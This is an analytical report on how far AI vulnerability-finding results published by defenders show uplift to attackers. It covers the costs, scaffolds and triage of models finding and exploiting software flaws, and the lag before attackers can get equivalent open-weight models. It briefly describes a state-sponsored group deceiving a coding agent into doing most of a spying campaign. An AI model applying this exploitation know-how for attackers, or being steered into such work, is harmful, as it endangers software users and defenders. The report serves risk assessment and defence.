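# Inferring help to attackers from AI bug-hunting by defenders

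## What AI bug-hunting results report, and what uplift means

Some software flaws let an outsider make a program do what its owner forbids. For decades people found these flaws by reading code or by fuzzing, which is feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Since 2024, systems that run on large language models have found them too, at first one at a time and by 2026 in the thousands. Nearly all the published finds come from defenders: AI labs, large technology companies, security firms and research teams that report a flaw so that somebody can fix it. Forecasters and governments often want to know how much the same technology helps attackers. Defenders' results are indirect evidence on that question, and how useful that evidence is depends on who the attacker is and what that attacker could already do.

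### The vocabulary, from one flaw

In autumn 2024, Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of vulnerability researchers, announced that an AI agent named Big Sleep had found a bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine. SQLite numbers the columns of a table and uses −1 to stand for a row's own identifier. One function didn't account for that value. A one-line database query made it turn the −1 into −2 and use the result as a position in a short list in memory, so it wrote data before the start of the list, overwriting other data.

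That is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner forbids. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect such as running commands on the target. Big Sleep's query crashed a test build of SQLite, which proved that the flaw was real. An attacker would also have had to turn the stray write into control of the program. Google thought this was probably possible, but the agent stopped at the crash.

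A model can be good at finding flaws and nearly useless at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic with vulnerabilities that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them remotely. It did write exploits that gave an ordinary local user full control of the machine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also distinguishes discovery from exploit development, and adds that an attack needs both.

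A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, or one that attackers use before its public disclosure. The SQLite bug was a zero-day until early October 2024, when Google reported it and the developers fixed it the same day. The faulty code had not yet gone into an official release, so no ordinary user ran it. If it had been released, the fix would have made the bug an n-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed or patched but can still be exploited on systems that haven't been updated. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to n-days, and point out that attackers can use a patch to find the vulnerability it fixes. Fixing released software therefore protects users who update, but also helps attackers target those who don't.

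A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, splits up the job and filters the output. Big Sleep's scaffold let the model Gemini 1.5 Pro browse the code and run a debugger. It started each search from a recent change to SQLite and prompted the model to look for related problems that the change had left unfixed. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a far more elaborate scaffold with more than 100 specialised agents, some of which argue for and against each suspected flaw before others try to trigger it.

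Triage means checking which reported flaws are real, new and serious, and it reduces large counts. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives an unusually full breakdown. XBOW sells an automated penetration tester, a system that probes websites for weaknesses. In June 2025 it reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite outsiders to report flaws. The tester had submitted nearly 1,060 reports, and XBOW's security staff read each one before it was sent. At the time of writing, the companies had resolved 130 and acknowledged another 303 without fixing them. They had marked 208 as duplicates and 209 as merely informative.

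### Who has published AI finds

The year after Big Sleep's first find, the US defence research agency, DARPA, finished a two-year contest for automated bug-finding systems. According to its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, plus 18 that nobody had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams found 83 more real flaws in a paid follow-up hunt that ended in March 2026. The start-up AISLE concentrated on OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Fort counts 20 vulnerabilities across three releases between September 2025 and April 2026, one of high severity and many minor, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*.

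The scale of reported results grew from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would withhold Mythos Preview from general release and give it to defenders. These were partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* put the total for the project's first month above 10,000. In May Microsoft said its own system had found 16 flaws in Windows, four of them critical. OpenAI runs a programme for vetted defenders called Daybreak. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it reported many findings, including two flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine that an attacker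 could have chained together. Its counts for open-source projects again shrink at each stage, from 858 issues identified to 263 patches produced and 143 patches accepted by the projects' maintainers.

Adding these figures together would make no sense because they count different things. DARPA's 54 were flaws with a known answer, XBOW's 1,060 were submissions, and Glasswing's thousands were mostly still waiting for a fix when Anthropic announced them. Most of the publishers sell the model or the service, which is a reason to prefer numbers that an outsider has confirmed, such as accepted patches.

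### Uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the extra harm that a person becomes able to do with a leading AI model, over and above what ordinary tools would have allowed. For a particular attacker with a particular aim, this becomes a difference between two probabilities:

U = P(success with AI) − P(success at baseline)

The formula is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in filling it in. "Success" might mean finding one zero-day or breaking into one company within a month, and for the same model, U can be large for the first and close to zero for the second.

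A claim about uplift also has to specify the attacker. A low-skill attacker is a person or small group unable to find new vulnerabilities or write exploits unaided. A well-resourced attacker is a state service or an organised criminal group with its own experts, money and tools. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer scale of five tiers, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. Two kinds are enough here to show that attackers start with very different capabilities.

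The baseline is what an attacker would achieve without the AI in question, using the best tools otherwise available. Those tools include fuzzers, published exploits and, by now, older AI models. As an invented example, suppose an attacker succeeds 10% of the time with no AI, 14% with a model that anyone can already download, and 15% with a new one. AI as a whole has raised this attacker's success rate by five percentage points, of which the new model added one. Murray and colleagues set their baseline at little or no use of AI, so their estimates concern AI as a whole and shouldn't be attributed to the newest model.

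A well-resourced attacker's baseline can be so high that AI provides little uplift. In 2025 Big Sleep found another flaw in SQLite, which Google's *A summer of security* describes as having been known only to threat actors. An AI bug-hunter might help those attackers elsewhere, but finding this flaw would have given them nothing new.

Uplift measured in percentage points can rank two attackers in the opposite order from uplift measured as a ratio. Suppose AI raises a low-skill attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%, and a well-resourced attacker's from 60% to 75%. The low-skill attacker gains more as a ratio (5 against 1.25), but the well-resourced attacker gains more in points (15 against 4). If each makes 1,000 attempts, AI adds 40 successes for the low-skill attacker and 150 for the well-resourced one, so here the difference in points is the better guide to damage. But if many low-skill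 attackers make 10,000 attempts between them while the well-resourced attacker still makes 1,000, AI adds more successes for the low-skill group, 400 against 150. U covers only one attempt and doesn't measure how many people try, how often they try, or how much each success harms the victim, so Murray and colleagues model those quantities separately.

Ratios can also mislead when the attacker's starting success rate is very low or already high. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold increase, but the attacker still fails 99 times in 100. An attacker who already succeeds 60% of the time can't improve by more than a factor of about 1.7, however good the model is.

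The literature uses "uplift" for both a ratio and a difference. Murray and colleagues define "efficacy uplift" as the probability of success with AI divided by the probability at baseline. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report a difference. In their randomised trial with 2025 chatbots, AI access raised completion of the easiest attack chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technically trained participants, though most of the study's uplift estimates were not statistically significant. These figures are already dated, since Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available. An "uplift of five" could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 60%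 to 65%, and readers can't tell which without the baseline.

### Three claims that headlines merge

"AI can now hack" usually combines three claims: that a model can find flaws, that an attacker can use such a model, and that attacks will increase. Each needs its own evidence, but even careful writers conflate them. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, presents one summer's news as a single progression in which hackers proved the concept, industry institutionalised it and "criminals operationalized it". Its evidence for the earlier stages is XBOW's ranking, the DARPA final and Big Sleep. It calls DARPA's 54 flaws "new vulnerabilities", although the organisers had planted them. Its evidence of criminal use is real but of a different kind: malware that asked a language model for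 commands, an extortionist who used Claude to break into networks and sort through stolen data, and a criminal who used it to write ransomware. As the essay describes them, none of these cases involves a criminal using AI to discover a new vulnerability. The progression makes it look as if criminals had taken over the bug-hunters' results, when the cases show only that both groups used AI.

When a defender uses AI to find a flaw, the result is direct evidence only for the claim that a model can find flaws. Even then, the result depends on the whole setup, including the model, its scaffold, the budget and the experts who checked the output. Fort and Microsoft both argue that the surrounding system matters more than the model. Both have products to sell on that basis, but if they are even partly right, "the model found it" overstates the result.

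Whether an attacker can use such a model depends on whether they can get access to it, or to one equally capable, and supply the rest of the setup. Some of what defenders publish bears on this. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and woke to a complete, working exploit. That is good evidence that the user's expertise now matters less, but the engineers worked for the company that built the model, and the public could not use it at the time.

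The claim that attacks will increase is even further from what the results show, and a find can count against it. Big Sleep found the 2024 SQLite bug before it shipped, which removed an opportunity for attackers. Thousands of such finds leave attackers with less to exploit if maintainers fix the bugs and users install the fixes, but the same finds become thousands of n-days if the fixes come slowly. Attackers also have to want what AI offers, and a gang that already gets in through n-days may have little use for a new zero-day.

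### Why forecasters count bug finds anyway

People count the bugs that AI finds because there are public records of them. Each publicly recorded vulnerability normally gets a CVE number, from the shared catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and the record often names the finder. For example, the entry for CVE-2025-11187 in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* gives the date (27 January 2026), the severity (moderate), the three discoverers, two of them from AISLE, and the person who wrote the fix. A forecaster can use such records to write a question with a closing date and a clear answer, and to check a company's claims.

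Counts from these records over time are a rough measure even of what AI can do. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just as Mythos Preview reached defenders. But spending on the search jumped in the same weeks, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as intensively.

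No comparable series exists for attackers. Defenders gain credit, customers or a safer product by publishing the flaws they find, but an attacker who publishes a flaw loses the use of it because the maker will fix it. Attackers therefore have every reason to keep both the flaw and the method secret. An investigator who reconstructs a break-in may recover the exploit, but its code may not show whether a person or a model found the flaw.

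## What the defenders supplied, and which parts an attacker would lack

Attackers keep their methods secret, so an estimate of what AI gives them has to start from what defenders did and subtract whatever a given attacker wouldn't have. A published find depends on the model, the scaffold around it, the computing budget, the target's source code, an automatic check that separates real flaws from imagined ones, and experts who triage the output. Some of these six inputs are easy to get, and an attacker can do without others because they aren't trying to produce a good bug report. Anthropic's April 2026 account of Mythos Preview is a good case to examine because it describes most of the inputs, and outsiders have since tested several of them.

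### The Mythos Preview pipeline

Carlini and colleagues used the same procedure to find all the flaws they describe in open-source programs. They put the program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Mythos Preview as the model. The one-paragraph prompt essentially asked the agent to find a security vulnerability. The agent then read code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and used a debugger where that helped. Finally, it either reported no bug or wrote a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem.

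Copies of the same agent would tend to find the same bug, so the researchers told each copy to concentrate on a different file. They had Claude rate the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet would get a 5. The agents began with the 5s and worked down. Another Mythos Preview agent then read each report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting, which removed bugs that would affect almost nobody. Human contractors validated the most severe findings before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

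The agents had an automatic check for most of the flaws in the report. These were memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't touch, and a standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects them as they happen. An agent that suspects such a flaw can build an input, run it, and see whether the tool reports an error. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that the older Opus 4.6 had found, every one was real. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect logic bugs, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose the near-perfect check there. So a tiny false-alarm rate on memory errors is weak evidence about how well the same model would do against a company's web application.

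Lacking source code adds a step to an attacker's search for flaws, but a model as strong as Mythos Preview can still find them. Attackers can read the same open-source code as defenders. With closed-source software, only the maker has the source and everyone else has the compiled program, so Anthropic had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from the compiled version and then search both together. The search found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that gave full control of a smartphone.

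### What a find costs

The best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anyone who can reach an OpenBSD machine over the network can use the flaw to crash it. About a thousand runs over OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed.

The average run therefore cost about $20, and $50 would have bought two or three. If one run in a thousand finds this flaw, two or three runs have about a 1 in 400 chance of finding it. This estimate is rough because the agents looked at different files and started with the most likely ones. The $20,000 is a fair price for the search, and Carlini and colleagues say the $50 makes sense only in hindsight.

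Someone who needed the most serious OpenBSD flaw would have had to pay the full $20,000, but the same runs produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was a few hundred dollars. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that decodes video, cost roughly $10,000, and the flaw Anthropic featured would be hard to exploit. Both are also projects where the search went well enough to write about. A forecaster would want the average cost over every project, including those where the search found nothing, plus the wages of the people who set up the runs and checked the results. Anthropic doesn't give those figures.

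Starting from a known flaw is much cheaper because it skips the search. It took Mythos Preview under a day and less than $2,000 to turn already-patched Linux flaws into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. All of these sums are small for a state or a ransomware gang, but a low-skill attacker would take a serious risk by spending $20,000 before finding anything.

### How much of the work the scaffold did

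The Mythos Preview scaffold was a coding agent with a paragraph of instructions, a ranking of files and a second look at each report. Most attackers couldn't build an elaborate scaffold, but a competent programmer could rebuild something close to this one from the description above. Big Sleep, in 2024, needed purpose-built tools and a recent code change to start from, and DARPA's finalists had two years to engineer their systems. Good results seem to have required less scaffolding as models improved.

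Elaborate scaffolds aren't scarce either. According to HeroDevs' *EOL Software*, the teams in DARPA's contest released all their tools as open source. In May 2026 Anthropic began offering qualifying customers the harness that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview. The harness maps a codebase, starts the scanning agents, triages the findings and writes reports.

A comparison between models also suggests that much of the success came from the model. Anthropic regularly runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and grades the worst crash on a five-step scale. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the third step once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. The targets and the grading were the same, so a better scaffold probably doesn't explain a gap that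 large.

The case for worrying about low-skill attackers rests largely on the Anthropic engineers without formal security training who got a working exploit overnight. This is an anecdote, and it leaves out how many engineers tried, how many failed, and what the targets were. The engineers also had advantages over an outsider besides the unreleased model. Their company could pay for the runs, and they probably also had a working scaffold to copy, experience running agents, and colleagues who could tell them which results mattered. It is unclear how well an outsider would do without these advantages.

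Experts also helped with the most dramatic exploits. Mythos Preview found browser flaws and built the first stage of an attack from them unaided, but the researchers then worked with it to make the attack more severe. The result was a web page that could write to the core of a visitor's operating system.

Access to the model differs from the other inputs because the company controls it. An ordinary customer of a leading lab gets a model with safeguards that block some security work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had widened a scheme that gives approved security teams a version with fewer safeguards. An attacker with an ordinary account may therefore get less help than an approved defender from nominally the same model. Companies don't have that control over open-weight models, which are catching up with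 the leading labs' models.

### AISLE's test of cheaper models

If small, free models could find the same flaws, restricting the best model would achieve little. Fort tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within two days of Anthropic's announcement. Mythos Preview's most impressive find was a flaw in the file-sharing server of the FreeBSD operating system. The flawed function copies up to 400 bytes from an incoming message into a space with 96 bytes left, so any excess overwrites memory that controls what the program does next. Fort's company, AISLE, showed the function to eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, in a single request without tools. All eight spotted the problem. The smallest had 3.6 billion active parameters and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

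The OpenBSD flaw was harder. To see it, a model has to notice that the code doesn't check one end of a range, and that a suitably extreme value then makes two contradictory comparisons both true. Of the eight models, only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole chain, and Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

Critics objected that AISLE had done the hard part itself. Mythos Preview had to find the right file among the many in FreeBSD's kernel, whereas the small models received a single function and an explanation of where its data came from. For OpenBSD, AISLE's prompt also directed attention to how the comparisons behave when numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to Anthropic's conditions, giving Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several open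 models the relevant files, a set of tools and a plain instruction to find vulnerabilities. None of the models found either flaw.

Fort concedes much of this. He calls the tests narrow probes and says they don't show that open models can discover and weaponise such a flaw from start to finish. But he argues that a well-designed scaffold would isolate the code, for instance by passing every function in a project to a cheap model. That seems right for the isolation but is less convincing for the hint, since if the flaw's location is unknown, the scaffold would have to try every plausible hint on every function.

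Chase Brower made a sharper criticism. He gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then repeated the test with six models, running each three times on the flawed code and three times on the repaired code. Every model found the flaw in every run on the flawed code. On the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three runs. Qwen3 32B was right twice and Codestral once, and the other three models reported a vulnerability every time.

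This weakens the eight-out-of-eight result, because a model that calls everything vulnerable would have scored the same. The result still counts for something, since the models also worked out roughly how much data would spill over, which takes some understanding. False alarms matter a lot when flaws are rare. Suppose a scaffold passes 10,000 functions to a cheap model, and ten of them are flawed. If the model catches all ten but also flags 5% of the sound ones, it returns about 510 alarms, of which 500 are false. The 5% is invented, and AISLE didn't measure the rate on ordinary code. Repaired code is probably a harder test than most, because it looks so much like flawed code.

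Fort replied that this gap is why the surrounding system matters, since it has to catch the model's mistakes. AISLE sells such a system, but the reply is sound. A well-resourced attacker can build a system that tests each report against a running copy of the software and discards those that fail. A low-skill attacker with a cheap model and no such system gets 510 confident reports and no way to choose among them.

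AISLE also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their reasoning about which of the system's protections were missing was sensible, but none proposed Mythos Preview's solution to the lack of space, which was to split the attack across several requests. Some suggested other routes that looked plausible, but AISLE didn't run any of them.

### A better model, or more searching

The computing budget may explain more of the surge in finds than the model does. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It could not estimate a similar trend for finding flaws in source code, because models already scored near the maximum on the available tests. The remaining evidence was the number of published vulnerabilities,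 which had risen together with spending. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. That advantage might consist mainly of fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws are serious.

If older models could have found many of the same flaws, Mythos Preview adds less to an attacker's ability to find them, but only because attackers could already find more than it seemed. Attackers with money could have been running such searches with older models for months before Mythos Preview existed.

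A scan with Mythos Preview found little in curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, after other AI tools had already searched it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that those tools, including AISLE's, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before the scan, probably including a dozen or more vulnerabilities. In May, somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false positives that described documented behaviour, and the last was an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI reports four false positives, but Stenberg's account is first-hand.) Stenberg saw no evidence that the set-up found more advanced kinds of flaws than earlier tools had.

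One person ran the scan once, on one of the most heavily checked programs in existence, and Stenberg allows that the model may do better elsewhere. It evidently did on Firefox, where Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities found while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of the browser. But AISLE says its own system later found six more flaws in curl that the scan had missed, each with its own CVE number. If so, a good system using other models outperformed the best model used once, at least on curl. An attacker choosing a target would avoid curl anyway and look for software that nobody has scanned.

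### What triage removes

Human review lowers most of the headline numbers. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors had checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports by hand, agreeing exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them and coming within one level of it in 98%. By September, some entries in Anthropic's public ledger of its findings in open-source software carried both Claude's rating and the maintainer's. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the two for the security firm VulnCheck. Claude had rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%, so they must have disagreed on at least 40% of the findings.

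The ratings differ partly because a contractor judges the flaw itself, while a maintainer also knows whether anyone runs the code in the way the attack requires. The samples also differed, because Anthropic had sent its contractors the reports that looked most severe. The trend was already visible in May, when Anthropic reported on reviews of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. The maintainers' view is probably the better guide to uplift, because an attacker needs flaws that work on software as people actually run it.

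The latest version of the dashboard that accompanies the ledger, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November, gives these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has triaged it, so 37,966 is a count of leads. The 6,009 confirmed findings give a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that this rate covers only the 17% or so of candidates that the firms have reviewed. The confirmed findings also include flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The firms did not check 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before they went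 to maintainers.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, and puts the number of fixes at 217, which counts only ledger entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen shows that the dashboard's figure of 629 includes those entries plus other flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a second entry for one of its own findings, so VulnCheck is wrong to interpret the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first. Garrity's September review provides better evidence of rival discoveries, because it counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Where other people found those flaws independently, an attacker might have too.

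The small number of patches doesn't mean the other candidates are false. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity) calculated that at the pace of the first 60 days, the company would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at the time. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's response, a service called OSS Scanner that sends the model's reports without human review to projects that sign up.

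Curl signed up, which provides a rare sample of the untriaged output. In early November OSS Scanner sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* classifies five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 as ordinary bugs, and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real defect, close to Anthropic's 94.2%, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Both sides of the quarrel over Glasswing can be right, because the model usually finds a real defect but is much less often correct that the defect is a security problem.

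### The checks an attacker can skip

An attacker could skip much of this triage. Attackers don't need an agreed severity rating, a readable report or a suggested patch, and they don't have to spend weeks coordinating disclosure with a volunteer. They can use a known flaw as long as it still works, and one that the maintainers have decided not to fix could be very useful to them. A defender who scans a thousand projects has to deal with every serious finding, whereas an attacker may need just one. The human work that slows progress through Anthropic's ledger would therefore hardly slow an attacker.

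Attackers do need an exploit that works on the victim's machine, which is in some ways a stricter test than a maintainer's. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, note that a real attack may allow only one attempt, so reliability matters a great deal. They report that the published exploits for one flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

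A working demonstration can be far from a practical attack, as a serious flaw in curl shows. Luna Tong, an Anthropic researcher, found the flaw with OSS Scanner and supplied a working demonstration in which a malicious server runs its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Curl's developers rated its severity high, and Stenberg called it one of the worst in a long time. But daniel.haxx.se lists several conditions for an attack in practice. The victim has to upload a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server. The attacker has to know the processor type, and the victim's memory has to be laid out in a particular way. That layout varies between Linux versions and between programs that use curl. Stenberg expects most attempts would only crash the program.

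A model that can write exploits also makes up for some of the missing experts. A low-skill attacker can't judge whether a report of a memory error is true, but can run an exploit on a test machine and see whether it gives control. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms comes partly from its ability to write exploits, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. With a weaker model, the same attacker would have to guess which reports are true. The model's skill at exploitation therefore matters more to this attacker than the number of flaws it can find.

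### Why finding and exploiting need separate estimates

In the Firefox experiment by Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181 from the same flaws. In 29 further cases, Mythos Preview got partway to an exploit by taking control of a processor register. Anyone who judged the danger to Firefox by the number of flaws Opus 4.6 found would have greatly overestimated it in March and had no warning of the jump in April.

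In the 181 successes, the exploits ran in a test program without Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised web page. An attacker targeting real Firefox users would need a further exploit to get past the sandbox.

Two academic benchmarks have since measured exploitation separately, by giving the model the flaw and asking only for the exploit. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, with that engine's own sandbox switched on. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran code of its choice with 21 of them. Only one other model did so, with two flaws, and it needed a proprietary scaffold. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, a two-hour limit and most of the protections switched off. On it, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. Both benchmarks provide information about the flaw that someone searching for zero-days would first have to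 discover. They are closest to the situation of an attacker working from a published patch, who never needed the defenders' search for new flaws.

The FreeBSD flaw is the clearest case of a model both finding a bug and exploiting it. After several hours of scanning, with no human help beyond the first request, Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit that lets anyone on the internet take control of the server. This result supports a much stronger inference about attackers than a thousand ledger entries that stop at a crash. The table shows how to adjust the inference when an attacker lacks one of the inputs.

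| Input | Who has it | How its absence changes the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Leading labs and approved defenders first; ordinary customers get it with safeguards; anyone can run open-weight models | A large reduction, especially for exploits. The result then shows what attackers could do later, once they have an equivalent |
| Scaffold | Simple ones are easy to copy and some elaborate ones are public; well-resourced attackers can build their own | A small reduction if the defender's scaffold was simple. A large one if a weak model depended on it |
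| Computing budget | Labs, large companies, states and organised criminals; few low-skill attackers | Scale down the number of searches. Use the cost of the whole search, never that of the successful run |
| Source code | Everyone, for open-source software; only the maker, for closed software | No change for open source. For closed software, a moderate reduction, smaller if the model can reconstruct the code |
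| Automatic check of success | Anyone who can run a copy of the target, for memory errors; hard to arrange for logic bugs | False alarms pile up. Low-skill attackers lose most, because they can't sort them by hand |
| Expert triage | Labs, security firms and well-resourced attackers | A small reduction if the model delivers working exploits. A large one for low-skill attackers if it delivers only reports |

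## When attackers could have an equivalent model

In April 2026, the input attackers most clearly lacked was Mythos Preview itself. The access lag is the time between when a leading lab's model first has a capability and when attackers can use an equivalent model. Adding this lag to the release date of the defenders' model gives a rough date from which attackers could try the same kind of bug-hunting.

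The count should start when the lab releases the model, because researchers measure the lag between releases. Flaws found with the model often become public much later, since maintainers need time to write a fix. If a company announces a flaw in September that it found with a model released in April, five months of the lag have already passed. The count should start even earlier if an older model could also have found the flaw, and AISLE's test of small models suggests that older models could have done some of the work.

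### How a model reaches attackers

Of the ways attackers could get an equivalent model, open-weight release is the easiest to put a date on, because it happens in public. Anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored, and the developer can't take it back. But running a large model is harder than downloading it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A state can run such a model on its own machines, but most low-skill attackers would have to rent it from a hosting company, which could monitor them.

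Attackers can also use a company's public product from the day it launches. But they get only the help its safeguards allow, and the company can watch for misuse and close accounts.

The remaining route is to misuse or steal access. An attacker might do this by deceiving the company, taking over a customer's account or stealing the model's weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a state-sponsored group that in 2025 deceived Anthropic's coding agent into doing most of the work of a spying campaign. That group had almost no access lag, at least until Anthropic detected it. Nobody can forecast from benchmarks when attackers will gain access this way, so an open-weight release is best treated as the latest date on which they gain it.

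### The UK study of open-weight models

The most detailed measurement of the lag comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, analysing compiled programs and attacking websites. It rated 18 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as the best models of four months earlier, Claude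 Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Starting with access to the network, a model has to complete a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so it ended level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading model in cybersecurity.

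AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests through most of 2025. The range is for the best open-weight model of the time, which lagged by about four months on short tasks and nearly seven on a long attack. V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network was longer than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it can't keep a long job on track, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

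Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. Lyptus Research studied 291 tasks and estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

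| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task |
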